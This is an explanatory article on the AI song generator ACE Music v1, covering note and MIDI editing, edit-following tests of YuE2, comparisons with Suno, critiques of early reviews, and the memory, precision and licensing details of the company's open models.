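Timedomain's documented tools for editing notes are in ACE Studio, its separate desktop program. Notes appear as blocks on a grid, with pitch on the vertical axis and time on the horizontal, and users can change each note's pitch, timing and lyrics. ACE Studio's *How to generate AI singing voice from MIDI & lyrics?* explains that each note carries one syllable, so the program spreads "paradise" over three notes. To hold "love" across several notes, the user types the word on the first and a hyphen on each of the others. ACE Studio's *Editing Notes* describes a tool that splits a note so one syllable can move between pitches. The cut snaps to the grid unless the user holds down a key.

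Users can also change the vocal delivery without editing the notes. Walden lists controls for power, softness, breathiness and chest voice, all of which can vary during a song. Chords are harder to change. ACE Studio has a chord track, but it only plays a simple piano part, and changing a chord there doesn't change the vocals or the other instruments. A user who wants a different chord in the chorus has to adjust every part by hand. Tempo changes apply to MIDI notes but not to recorded audio.

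These features aren't aimed at beginners. When 硅星人's reporter opened the program, it showed a bare multitrack screen with the manual behind a small icon, and Guo Jing admitted that the product isn't self-explanatory.

The bigger limitation is that ACE Studio's note editor didn't work on generated songs when Walden tried it in March 2026. The whole-song feature delivered vocals as audio, and Walden wanted an option to receive them as editable notes, calling this the missing link. ACE Music v1 entered the vocal ranking eight months later, so the company may have added the option since. Adding it should be easier with v1, which already has the notes.

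A user can edit a song's vocal notes indirectly by downloading the song from ACE Music and separating it in ACE Studio into stems, which are recordings of the individual parts. According to ACE Studio's feature list, the program's Vocal to MIDI function then converts the singing into notes and lyrics. After correcting the notes, the user picks one of the program's voices to sing them.

This replaces the original singer with someone else. ACE Studio can clone a voice, but Walden suspects that a good clone takes a large and varied collection of clean recordings, which one song can't supply. Vocal to MIDI also works best on singing without harmonies, reverb or delay, and a finished pop song usually has all three.

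### One wrong note, repaired three ways

The invented tune in the previous section begins G, A, B, D and then returns to B. Suppose it opens the chorus, and the user finds the D too high and wants to lower it a third to B. At 96 beats per minute, the D lasts about 0.6 seconds.

The user could ask for a new song with the same words, but the new melody may have no equivalent of the wrong note, and the singer, chords and arrangement will probably change too. When M-A-P generated pairs of planned songs from the same request, the melodies in each pair had little in common. An ACE Music user might do better by supplying the corrected melody in custom mode, which should bring back the tune, though with a new performance.

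Regenerating a passage keeps the rest of the recording. Gong and colleagues' earlier open model, ACE-Step 1.5, can do this on the hosting platform Scenario. The user enters a start and an end in seconds, and the model rebuilds everything in between without changing the song's total length. To give the new note a natural lead-in, the user might select the whole first bar, which lasts 2.5 seconds, but the model would then replace all the drums, bass and singing in that bar. Start and end times don't specify which pitch to sing, so the D might stay while the A before it changes. The voice or the background could also shift audibly where the new passage meets the old one.

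The repair is to replace "d2" with "B2" in the written score, or to change note number 74 to 71 in a MIDI file. The chord can stay, since a G major chord contains both B and D. If a guitar doubles the tune, its D needs the same correction.

When you edit a note, ACE Studio renders only the vocal part again, so the band stays the same, although the singer may slide into the neighbouring notes differently. YuE2 keeps the rest of the score but generates the whole recording again, so changing one note can also change the voice, the drum fills and the mix. ACE Music v1 also makes its audio from a score, so it may do the same, but ACE hasn't explained whether the model can reuse any of the old audio.

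### Notes from the score and notes from the recording

"MIDI export" can mean that a song generator converts a score it has generated to MIDI, or that a separate program transcribes the notes from the finished recording.

A MIDI file made from the score contains exactly the notes the model planned, though the singer may occasionally depart from them. The file is also limited to what the score contains, so one made from a lead sheet like YuE2's would lack drums and bass, and the conversion software would have to decide how to play each chord.

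Transcribing audio introduces errors because the program has to infer each note from a mixture of sounds. A sung D at 587 hertz also produces overtones, including the D an octave higher at 1,175 hertz and almost exactly an A at 1,762 hertz. If a keyboard plays that A at the same moment, the two sounds overlap and the program may miss one. Singers also slide between pitches, so it isn't always clear where one note stops and the next starts. Reverb makes notes seem longer than they were.

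Sound On Sound describes these problems in a guide to one audio-to-MIDI converter. The software detects transients, the sudden jumps in volume at the start of sounds, and puts a drum note at every one, even where there was no drum. It can only write kick, snare and hi-hat notes, so it can't represent a roll on the toms. The guide says conversion works best on a clip with a single part but can still be useful for working out more complicated music.

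In M-A-P's tests, SheetSage2 had an F1 of 82.5% for sung pop melodies, which fell to 75.3% when it also had to follow instrumental melodies. A note counted as correct only if it began within 50 milliseconds of the real one. Even at 82.5%, about 7 notes in a 40-note chorus would be wrong if missed and false notes are equally common. Someone who transcribed the chorus to fix one bad note would first have to find and correct several transcription errors.

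Transcription works on any recording, whichever model made it, and can include the whole band. *Dettato* (青小蛙, 2026) describes an open transcription model from KobiMusic that runs on a user's own computer and produces a MIDI file with a separate track for each instrument and one for the drums. A producer who wants to replace the bass line would find that more useful than an accurate lead sheet.

### How reliably YuE2 follows an edit

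M-A-P tested whether YuE2 could change one feature of a song without changing the others. The researchers took the first score YuE2 had written for each of WildSongBench's 192 requests and edited the melody, chords, rhythm, key and tempo separately. Melody and rhythm edits affected up to four bars of the first chorus, and the rhythm edits swapped the lengths of neighbouring quarter and eighth notes. Chord edits extended to matching phrases elsewhere, and key and tempo changes applied to the whole song.

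YuE2 then generated complete songs from both the edited and unedited scores, with the same lyrics, style and settings. It made two recordings of each version from different random seeds. M-A-P kept all 3,844 recordings, including the bad ones. Its programs transcribed them and music experts corrected the transcriptions, except for tempo, which another program estimated directly from the audio.

| Edit | Edit followed | Unedited melody kept | Unedited chords kept |
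|---|---|---|---|
| Melody | 84.2% | 93.1% | 94.1% |
| Chords | 79.5% | 93.4% | 90.2% |
| Rhythm | 73.4% | 94.3% | 93.1% |
| Key | 90.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Tempo | 95.7% | not reported | not reported |

The percentages in the second column aren't directly comparable. The melody figure is the share of edited notes sung at exactly the new pitch, and the chord figure is the share of the edited passage that had the requested chord. A rhythm edit counted as successful if the gap between two notes was within an eighth of a beat of the new timing and closer to it than to the old timing. The key test gave partial credit for related keys. The tempo test was the most lenient because it also accepted half, double, a third or three times the requested tempo. Programs that estimate tempo often confuse these, but a user who asked for 96 beats per minute and got 48 would notice.

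The relevant result for fixing the wrong chorus note is the melody result. About one in six edited notes came out at a different pitch from the one requested. If failures were independent, at least one of two attempts would be right about 97% of the time. Failures probably aren't independent, because a note that fits its phrase badly may come out wrong every time.

The rest of the song mostly stayed as written. The edit probably caused only part of the remaining 6 to 10% disagreement, because YuE2 doesn't follow unedited scores perfectly either.

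But the last two columns cover only melody and chords. Since YuE2 generates a new full performance after every edit, a song could score well on both even if the singer sounds different and the drum pattern has changed. That may be fine for a songwriter still working on a demo, but it could be worse than the original mistake for someone who loved everything about a recording except one note.

Editing didn't noticeably lower the automatic scores. Songs with edited melodies, chords, rhythms or keys averaged 6.64 to 6.73 on SongBench, compared with 6.70 to 6.73 for the unedited versions. SongBench scored Suno v6 inaccurately, but it should be more reliable here because the same model made both sets of songs.

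### Letting a language model make the changes

ABC notation is plain text, so a chatbot can rewrite a score much as it rewrites code. The user could say that the fourth note of the chorus is a third too high and leave the chatbot to find that note in the score.

M-A-P tried this in a case study with the song *The Last Train*. A researcher used ordinary language to request changes. An agent, a language model that can carry out multi-step tasks, revised the score, lyrics and style description, and YuE2 then generated a recording of each version. Over nine steps and 14 recordings, a Mandarin pop song became an English jazz song with new chords, a rephrased melody and a saxophone interlude built on "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". The researcher set the direction and chose the final recording by listening.

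The case study covers only one song, and M-A-P selected which steps to show, so it doesn't establish how often an agent misunderstands a request or spoils a good passage. It does show that an agent would save the most work on large changes, such as turning a pop song into jazz, which means changing chords throughout and adjusting the melody to fit them. Moving one note takes a few seconds by hand.

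Claude's medley for ACE Music, which included 《晴天》 ("Sunny Day"), 《童话》 ("Fairy Tale") and 《江南》 ("Jiangnan"), was an even bigger job. At four beats to a bar, 88 bars in five minutes is about 70 beats per minute, a normal speed for a ballad. The length is therefore consistent with ACE Music having performed the whole score, but it doesn't show whether the notes were right.

量子位's account of the demonstration doesn't give the number of attempts or compare the recording with the score. Claude also wrote that score from scratch, which is a different task from repairing a finished song. DoNews writes that agents based on GPT or Claude can both write and revise scores before calling ACE Music. It's unclear how an ordinary subscriber would connect such an agent, or whether this requires a paid plan.

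### What Suno offers

Suno already had its own editing tools when 量子位 praised ACE's editable score. One of Shulman's examples of a plain-language edit in v6 is having a gospel choir sing the chorus. Such edits are convenient for changing a voice or a word, but none of Shulman's examples changes the pitch of a note.

Suno users can edit individual notes in Studio, a browser-based music-production program that requires a Premier subscription. In *Introducing Studio 2.0*, Phipps (2026) announced MIDI editing in August and called it the most requested addition. According to Suno's *MIDI in Studio*, users can drag notes to new positions, change their length and loudness, and snap them to the beat. A built-in synthesizer plays the notes. Users can also drag an audio clip onto a MIDI track to transcribe it, or have Suno generate new audio from the MIDI, according to Suno's help page for Studio 2.0.

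Since 4 November, Pro and Premier subscribers have also been able to start a song outside Studio from a MIDI file. Suno's *Start Songs with MIDI* (2026) explains that they can ask the model to play the notes exactly as written or develop a motif from them. At launch, the feature worked only with the less predictable v6-wild, an odd match for precise input. The announcement gives no figures for how closely the model follows the notes, so its accuracy can't be compared with YuE2's.

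Suno creates MIDI by transcribing audio. Suno's *Exporting from Studio* describes a "Get MIDI" command that analyzes one stem and costs 10 credits. That page seems to predate Studio 2.0, whose help page lists only WAV and MP3 as export formats, so the command may have changed. Phipps says Premier subscribers can export stems and multitrack audio from Studio without limit.

A Premier subscriber could repair the wrong chorus note in Studio by separating the vocals, transcribing them, correcting the D and any transcription errors, and generating a new vocal from the result. The new vocal might not line up with the original backing because, according to Suno's help page, new audio could fall slightly ahead of or behind the beat. In October, *Improvements to Studio* (2026) announced better detection of the first beat and a tool for stretching clips to fit.

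This workaround is much like the one in ACE Studio and has the same weakness, because both start by guessing the notes from a recording. ACE Studio is better for editing the vocal, since it ties each syllable to a note and lets the user correct both together. Users of ACE Music v1 could avoid the guessing if ACE gave them the score the model had already generated.

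## What reviewers heard, and where they found the songs weak

Early reviewers agreed that ACE Music v1 sings well but disagreed about how it handles less common styles. Decrypt, a news site that covers cryptocurrency and AI, praised the natural vocals and song structure on 11 November 2026 but found that the model had trouble with niche genres. Four days later, 量子位 tried several unusual genres and was pleased with all of them.

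### Three pairs against Suno v6

The writer at 量子位 approached the model as a music fan who knows no theory and can't arrange. The article opens with three pairs of songs. For each pair, ACE Music v1 and Suno v6 each made one song from the same request. The genres are math rock, K-pop and roots reggae, a bass-heavy Jamaican style from the 1970s. Readers can pick their favourites before the article reveals which model made each song.

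The writer thought ACE Music v1's voices were more natural than Suno v6's, especially in the K-pop song, where the female voice was bright and the words and breathing flowed smoothly. Suno's voices seemed to float, as if under a layer of electronic sound. The writer hesitated for a long time over some of the choices and doesn't name a winner for each pair.

量子位 says this game nearly reproduces the core of Artificial Analysis's method. The game hides the names from readers, but they had already seen in the headline that ACE beat Suno, and 量子位 gives no count of their choices. The only recorded result is one person's opinion, and 量子位 doesn't say that the writer listened blind.

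The article also doesn't explain how the writer chose the songs, which could matter more than the missing names. ACE Music returns two songs per request. If two models were equally good and a reviewer compared the better of two songs from one with a single song from the other, the first model would win two times out of three. That advantage equals about 120 points on the vocal ranking's scale, more than seven times ACE Music v1's lead. The writer mentions picking the better of two songs only for a later part of the trial, so the comparison with Suno may not have involved it.

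The choice of Suno model matters for the unusual genres. A reviewer testing imagination in math rock would have good reason to also include v6-wild, which is less predictable than v6.

### The rest of the trial

The writer then used ACE Music alone. The article describes about 14 songs the model made, including the three from the pairs.

| Part of the trial | Requests | The writer's reaction |
|---|---|---|
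| Foreign languages | an English song, an anime theme and a samba, then Thai, Singaporean and Indonesian styles | each style was recognizable almost at once |
| Background music | a piece for a restaurant | very familiar, like something from a clothing shop |
| Unusual genres | African instrumental music, psychedelic space rock and a sacred choir | surprisingly good |
| Chinese | a rap with dense lyrics about an internet meme | clear words and a catchy hook |

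The Chinese part also included a song in the style of older Hong Kong pop, and the writer liked it. ACE had supplied the song as a demonstration, so it reflects what the company considers good work and is weak evidence of what a user would get.

The writer's main criticism was that the Chinese singing had more room for improvement than the foreign singing. But the writer concedes that the foreign songs may have sounded good partly because mistakes were hard to notice in languages the writer didn't understand well. A Thai listener might have reached the opposite conclusion. The trial therefore shows that a Chinese speaker heard faults in ACE Music v1's Chinese singing, but not that the model sings Chinese worse than other languages.

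The rap seems to contradict the criticism of the Chinese singing, since the writer found its words clear at a density where a human rapper might have been hard to follow. Rap is a hard test of consonants and timing, but a rapper can let Mandarin's tones rise and fall as they do in speech. A slow ballad with long notes would have tested how well the model fits those tones to a melody. The writer doesn't say what was wrong with the Chinese singing, beyond a general remark that AI voices still sound like AI.

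The writer values getting two songs in under a minute because users can try again if they don't like the result, and compares this to drawing cards in a game of chance. The free plan allows only five tries a day, or about five minutes of waiting, so the speed is more useful to subscribers.

### A ballad, a funk song and a K-pop song

网易 praised three more songs on 20 November. The first was a ballad about close friends who drift apart and meet again by chance. The reviewer found the melody catchy and the lyrics vivid, expressing both youthful regret and an adult's acceptance.

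The funk song is more informative because the reviewer describes specific parts. The rhythm guitar, keyboard and slap bass played tightly together, and the arrangement had several layers without sounding crowded. A lead sheet would contain almost none of this, so if ACE Music v1 plans its songs with a score that simple, it must have created the groove while generating the audio.

In the K-pop song, several voices took turns with clean changes between short phrases, and a low, provocative rap section fitted in well. The reviewer compared the result to a big production for an established girl group. This supports 量子位's praise for the model's K-pop, though both reviewers were judging a popular style with well-known conventions. The ballad and the funk song aren't niche requests either, so 网易's praise for them doesn't conflict with Decrypt's reservation.

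### What it means to be weak in a niche genre

A model can fail at a genre by leaving out what defines it. In roots reggae, for example, the guitar or keyboard usually plays short chords between the main beats. A song with those chords on the beat would sound wrong to reggae fans, even if the singing was good.

The model could also get every convention right and still produce a dull song. Powell (2026), in *Who Is AI Music For?*, makes this complaint about Google's Lyria 3 Pro, which he calls "competent at mediocrity". He grants that its instruments and voices sound real, its songs have structure and its lyrics mostly make sense. But if asked for ska punk, he expects it to produce the kind of song an unnamed band plays in the background of a film about a college party, which would represent the genre without resembling any particular band's work.

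Lyria 3 Pro was 112 points below ACE Music v1 in the vocal ranking, so the complaint may not apply equally to both. Company rules may also be part of the reason songs sound generic. Suno, for example, blocks requests for a known artist's likeness, which rules out one obvious way to get a less generic result. Such rules don't fully answer Powell's objection, though, because a new band can have its own style without copying anyone.

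Much of 量子位's praise is for the same quality that bothers Powell. The writer liked the foreign songs because their origins were obvious, the space rock because it recalled early Pink Floyd, and the K-pop singer because she brought familiar voices to mind. A song could please a reviewer who wants it to sound like its genre but disappoint one who wants it to add something new. This difference in standards could explain much of the disagreement with Decrypt, even if both reviewers had heard similar songs.

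A generic song suits some customers, such as a restaurant owner who wants background music that won't interrupt conversation. Powell says you probably wouldn't notice a Lyria song in a coffee shop, and 量子位 recommends AI music for cafés, restaurants, travel videos and product advertisements.

Powell predicts that few people will choose to listen to much AI music, because none of these songs will become anyone's new favourite. Blind votes can't show whether Powell is right, because a favourite is a song people return to for months. The popularity of song generators can't show it either. Suno's users make more than 7 million songs a day, according to 网易, but many of those songs may be heard only by the person who made them.

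硅星人 describes a different kind of originality, in which people set their chat messages to absurdly catchy tunes and share the videos. The music can be ordinary because the joke is in the words. Reviewers who let the model write all the lyrics will miss this use, and may fault the model for lacking ideas that the user would normally supply.

### Why the reviews differ

The requests are one likely reason. Two of 量子位's three unusual pieces, the African music and the space rock, had no singing, so they couldn't have awkward lyrics or a voice that didn't suit the style. The vocal ranking also doesn't cover them.

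A reviewer's knowledge of the genre matters too. The writer praised the African piece for a rhythm that was hard to sit still to and said it was good music to write to. A musician from the region might ask which instruments were playing and whether their patterns were right. "African instrumental music" covers so many traditions that a model could satisfy the request with a pleasant mixture of them.

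Math rock would be an especially good test because its metres are irregular. If ACE Music v1 planned its songs in a notation as limited as YuE2's, it might produce suitably intricate guitar parts but keep a steady four beats to the bar. The writer defines the genre by its irregular rhythm but reports only that the songs were exciting. Counting the beats would have shown whether the songs had that rhythm.

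The tone of the Chinese coverage is another reason for caution. 量子位's headline says ACE flattened Suno on its debut, and the article excuses the weakness in Chinese singing as an industry-wide problem. 网易's headline asks how the team managed to beat Suno. Both outlets were reporting a Chinese company's victory over an American leader, and a reviewer celebrating that victory will probably be generous. To its credit, 量子位 included a criticism and admitted the limits of the writer's ear.

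Reviewers with studio experience have apparently written about ACE Studio but not yet about the new model. A reviewer for the Australian music magazine Mixdown found that ACE Studio 2.0's voices can pass for human when the user works on them deliberately. The reviewer needed about ten minutes of adjustments to get a polished vocal line, whereas ACE Music v1 has to make those choices itself. In October, before v1 entered the ranking, 硅星人 named the film composer Hans Zimmer and the producers Teddy Riley and Martin Garrix as users of the company's products. That is evidence that professionals find ACE's tools useful, but it doesn't show what they think of v1's songs.

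### How a model can lead overall and lose in some genres

Decrypt's criticism is compatible with first place in the vocal ranking. In an invented example, listeners compare two models, A and B, 1,000 times, with more requests for pop than for any other genre.

| Genre | Comparisons | Wins for A | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop | 500 | 290 | 58% |
| Hip-hop | 200 | 104 | 52% |
| Rock | 200 | 96 | 48% |
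| Niche genres | 100 | 34 | 34% |
| All | 1,000 | 524 | 52.4% |

Model A wins 52.4% of all comparisons, a lead of about 17 points, which is almost the same as ACE Music v1's lead over Suno v6. But it loses about two out of three comparisons in the niche genres, so a reggae fan who chose it for its overall rating would have picked the weaker model for that genre.

If niche genres made up 22% of the comparisons and the other three categories kept their proportions relative to one another, ACE Music v1's lead would disappear, even with both models unchanged.

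The real ranking combines votes against many opponents, but the same thing can happen there. Ratings by genre for ACE Music v1 would test Decrypt's criticism better than another handful of songs, though even they might miss the rarest styles.

### What a handful of songs can show

The dense rap shows that ACE Music v1 can sing fast Chinese lyrics clearly, at least to one native listener, but one song can't show how often it does so. If one song in ten came out badly, a reviewer would still have a 23% chance of making 14 songs without hearing a bad one.

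Picking the better of two songs hides even more failures. Suppose 30% of a model's songs are bad, and each song fails independently of the others. Three single songs would all be good only 34% of the time. If a reviewer made three pairs and kept the better song from each, all three would be good 75% of the time. This fairly reflects the experience of a user who is willing to choose between songs, but it makes the model look more reliable than it is.

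Small trials are much worse at ranking two close competitors. If ACE Music v1 really wins 52.3% of comparisons with Suno v6, it would win at least two out of three only 53% of the time, which is barely better than a coin toss. Even against Melodia v3, the lowest-ranked model, ACE Music v1 would do so only about 85% of the time.

Even in a short review, the reviewer can say what was wrong with a song. Thousands of votes for Suno's reggae song wouldn't show whether listeners disliked the other song's bass, lyrics or singer. For niche genres, a reviewer could write ten requests in advance, keep the first song each model made, and have someone else hide the models' names. A musician who plays the style could then check whether the math rock changed metre and the reggae chords fell between the beats, before saying which songs were worth hearing again.

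## The planned open-source version and the developer's record

Timedomain reportedly plans to release a lightweight open-source version of ACE Music v1 in late 2026. A reviewer could then run one request hundreds of times and count the bad songs, though this would test the lightweight version rather than v1 itself. The exact wording and date of the promise are unconfirmed, and so is any release by early December. DoNews doesn't mention the plan in its article on the win.

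The open version's size, licence and languages are also unknown. The bigger uncertainty for musicians is whether it would write an editable score before the sound, export that score as MIDI, or come with its training code. A "lightweight" model could keep the score and sing a little less well, or it could drop the score to save memory and so lose the feature that sets v1 apart from most of its rivals.

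### Open weights and open source

The company behind an open-weights model publishes the model's weights, or learned parameters, so people can run it on their own computers under its licence. Open source in the strict sense also requires publishing the training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled outsider to build a similar model. Companies often call both kinds of release "open source".

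If the developer releases only the weights, researchers could repeat the listening tests on v1's open version, and producers could keep using the same model for years. But they could not check whether a familiar-sounding chorus came from a song in the training data.

ACE-Step 1.5, the company's earlier open model, falls between the two. Gong and colleagues published the weights and the code to run it under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, changes and redistribution. Their README, the project's introductory page, also explains how to adapt the model with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. They estimate that adapting it to eight songs takes an hour on an RTX 3090, a high-end gaming card from 2020. The README doesn't include the training music or instructions for building the model from scratch.

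Even so, a downloaded copy gives users some protection against changes to a website. The same README advertised the ACE Music site as "100% free", but by November the site required the Creator plan for downloads and commercial use. Someone who had installed ACE-Step 1.5 could keep using it on the old terms.

### What the company has released so far

| Release | Date | Licence | Size of the sound model | Graphics memory |
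|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE-Step | May 2025 | Apache 2.0 | 3.5 billion parameters | not reported |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | January 2026 | MIT | 2 billion | under 4 GB at the lowest setting |
| ACE-Step 1.5 XL | 2 April 2026 | MIT | 4 billion | at least 12 GB, with 20 GB recommended |

The details of the first release come from ComfyUI Wiki's *ACE-Step*, a page on a site about software for running image and music models. It dates ACE-Step 1.5 to February 2026, although Gong and colleagues had submitted their technical report on 31 January. It also lists that model's licence as Apache 2.0, but the project's README, which is the better authority, gives MIT, as does the chip maker AMD. Both licences allow commercial use, so the discrepancy matters little to a songwriter.

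Three releases in 11 months make the promise of another believable. Two of the people in charge of ACE, Guo Jing and chief technology officer Zhao Wenxiao, also worked on the earlier models, and "ACE-Step 1.5" lists both as authors.

ACE may release less this time, though, because it published its earlier models with a partner and this one is its own flagship. ACE-Step was a joint project with StepFun, which co-led version 1.5, while NetEase describes ACE Music v1 as ACE's own model.

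The company also has more to lose commercially than it did with ACE-Step 1.5. The developers placed that model between Suno v4.5 and v5, so it was good but not ahead of the market leader. A free model almost as good as v1 could take customers from the company's $9.90 plan. Releasing a weaker version is an obvious compromise, and the company may be in no hurry to make it very good.

The popularity of its team's earlier models gives the company a reason to keep its promise of an open-source version. ACE-Step, ACE-Step 1.5 and YuE, which the team helped build, had more than 33,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by November, according to 量子位. Stars are bookmarks, so they indicate developers' interest but don't measure how many developers use the models or like the songs.

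YuE2 is the closest available substitute for an open v1 because, like v1, it writes a score before generating the audio. M-A-P published its weights in September, along with those of SheetSage2. ACE Studio is only one of eight institutions on the project page, so the release doesn't fulfil the promise of an open v1, but musicians can already download YuE2 and edit the scores it writes.

### Fewer parameters

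The simplest way to make a model lighter is to build it with fewer parameters. It then needs less memory and less computation per step, but it can store less of what it learned. A small song generator might handle ordinary pop well but imitate roots reggae only roughly.

ACE-Step 1.5 has two main parts, each in several sizes. A language model writes the plan, and a second network, the sound model, generates the audio from it. The language models are based on Qwen3, an open family of models from Alibaba.

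In the README, Gong and colleagues rate the language models by size:

| Language model | Composition | Copying a melody | Understanding audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | medium | weak | medium |
| 1.7 billion | medium | medium | medium |
| 4 billion | strong | strong | strong |

The ratings drop most for copying a melody. If a language model writes the score in v1, shrinking that model for the open version might damage the melody before any audio is generated. ACE hasn't explained v1's design in enough detail to tell. The ratings are also the developers' own judgments, given without test results.

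Doubling the sound model from 2 to 4 billion parameters raised the developers' quality rating of the basic version from medium to high. They rated turbo, the fastest version, "very high" at both sizes. Either the extra parameters did little for turbo or the scale is too coarse to show the improvement.

### Fewer steps

The sound model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, much as YuE2 does. It can correct its course if the steps are small and numerous, but with only a few large ones it tends to overshoot, and the result may be blurred or noisy.

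Distillation reduces this problem. The developers use a slow model as the teacher to train a faster student to reach a similar result in far fewer steps. The student learns to jump to roughly where a run of the teacher's small steps would have ended.

The slower versions of ACE-Step 1.5 take 50 steps, while turbo takes 8. The slower versions also use classifier-free guidance, which typically runs the network twice per step, once with the request and once without it, and exaggerates the difference so that the song follows the request more closely. Turbo doesn't use this guidance, so it needs about 8 runs of the network, compared with about 100 for the slower versions.

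| Version (2 billion parameters) | Steps | Quality | Diversity | Ease of adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | 50 | medium | high | easy |
| sft | 50 | high | medium | easy |
| turbo | 8 | very high | medium | medium |

Surprisingly, turbo, the fastest version, has the best quality rating. Its songs are less diverse than those of the base version, but so are those of sft, which takes all 50 steps and, unlike base, had a further round of training on selected examples. That training probably reduced the diversity, rather than turbo's use of fewer steps. By these ratings, turbo's only disadvantage compared with sft is that it is harder to adapt. I'd want blind votes before believing that using fewer steps doesn't make the songs sound worse.

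The base version can also do three tasks that sft and turbo can't, including pulling one instrument out of a mix and adding the missing parts to an unfinished song. If ACE publishes only a fast version of v1, users might lose features like these even if ordinary songs sound just as good.

Running fewer steps saves time but hardly any memory, because the computer has to hold the same parameters whether it uses them 8 times or 100. The developers report that turbo makes a full song in under 2 seconds on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, and in under 10 seconds on an RTX 3090. AMD measured ACE-Step 1.5 at about four times playback speed on one of its professional graphics cards and 1.8 times on its Ryzen AI Max+ processors. At those speeds, a three-minute song would take about 45 seconds on the graphics card and 100 seconds on the processors.

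### Lower precision

Developers can also store each parameter less precisely. Models commonly use 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter. An 8-bit version uses 1 byte, which can represent only 256 values.

If a group of parameters lies between −1 and 1, 256 evenly spaced values are about 0.0078 apart, so a parameter of 0.1234 is rounded to roughly 0.1255. One such error is harmless, and billions of them mostly cancel out, but they can add up in sensitive parts of a network. In a song, the result might be a rougher voice or a slurred word. The README includes no listening test of the 8-bit setting, so its effect on ACE-Step 1.5's output is unclear.

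### How much memory a song generator needs

The memory for a model's parameters is easy to calculate:

Memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The parameters alone of a 4-billion-parameter model take up 8 GB at 2 bytes each, 4 GB at 1 byte, and 2 GB at half a byte. The README lists around 9 GB for the XL sound model, which has about 4 billion parameters. The model may have slightly more than 4 billion, or the 9 GB may include some smaller parts.

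The largest language model adds another 8 GB, for a total of 17 GB. The computer also needs memory for the decoder that produces the final audio and for intermediate results, which is why the developers suggest a card with at least 24 GB for their best combination. With the smallest language model, the parameters would come to about 10 GB.

The XL version can run on a 12 GB graphics card with 8-bit parameters and offloading, which keeps some of the model in the computer's ordinary memory and moves it to the card only when needed. Offloading doesn't change the song, but moving the data takes time. However, the developers' table of recommendations doesn't include XL for cards below 16 GB.

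According to the same table, the ordinary version's sound model alone takes about 4.7 GB at full precision, so the claim of "less than 4GB" can hold only with compression. At 8 bits the model would take about 2.4 GB. For cards with 6 GB or less, the developers recommend turbo with 8-bit parameters, full offloading and no language model.

The version that fits on a cheap graphics card lacks the planner. Users can still write the lyrics and a detailed description themselves, but the model no longer turns a short prompt such as "a sad song about trains" into a plan. If ACE advertises a similarly low memory requirement for the open v1, it would be worth checking whether the model can still write a score at that setting.

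### Why the open version would start without a rating

A lighter model's recordings would differ from v1's, so Artificial Analysis would have to collect new votes for it, as it did for Suno v6 and v6-mini.

Suno's v6-mini is only 12 points behind v6, so a lighter version can stay close to the original. If the open version trailed v1 by the same amount, it would have 1148 points and be practically level with Suno v6. If it trailed by 50, it would have 1110 and rank below both Suno models. Even then, listeners would prefer v1 to it in only about 57 of 100 comparisons, so many users might be happy with the free version.

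The open version might not qualify for the vocal ranking, which requires models to write their own lyrics. If it is released without a language model, another program would have to write the lyrics, and listeners would be judging the two programs together.

People who run the model at home could also get different results from the ones evaluators heard, because they might use fewer steps, lower precision or a smaller language model to suit their hardware. A rating for the best setting on a 24 GB card would be a poor guide to songs made on a 6 GB laptop.

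### What the company says about its training data

ACE promotes its records of how professionals edit their songs, a kind of data that few competitors have. ACE Studio collects these records with users' permission, and the company told 量子位 that it had more than 3 million of them by September 2026. A record can include the chord the producer tried first and the vocal take they deleted, as well as the version they kept, which is all that a finished song contains.

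Such records could be valuable for training. If a producer changes a note and keeps the change, the record contains both versions and a professional's opinion of which is better. 量子位 describes a cycle in which better models attract more professionals, whose edits then improve the models.

The number is hard to interpret because one record could be a single corrected note or a whole evening's work. A user who chose to share their edits has also consented more fully than someone who accepted long conditions without reading them. Users can't give permission for music they don't own, so a singer who edits a cover version can share the edits but not the rights to the song.

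量子位 presents the records as an advantage for the company's models in general. It doesn't say whether ACE trained v1 on them, how many it used, or how much they improved the songs.

The company has also reportedly claimed that it trained ACE-Step 1.5 on licensed music, but the README doesn't list the sources, so it can't be used to check the claim. According to the README, the model could accidentally infringe copyright if a song's style is too similar to existing work. Users areーasked to check that their songs are original, which is sensible even if all the training music was licensed.

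This claim is separate from the licence on the model, though the two are easy to confuse. AMD describes ACE-Step 1.5 under a heading that begins "Commercially licensed", which refers to the MIT licence that lets people use the model in their business. A company can release a model under that licence regardless of what music it was trained on.

Neither claim covers ACE Music v1. The statement about licensed music concerns an older model, and the editing records aren't tied to a particular model. Subscribers who use their songs commercially therefore don't know which recordings v1 was trained on. At the launch of v6, Shulman at least named Warner, BMG and Believe as Suno's partners in the model. That could matter more than 16 points in a listening test to a film studio or an advertiser worried about a copyright claim.
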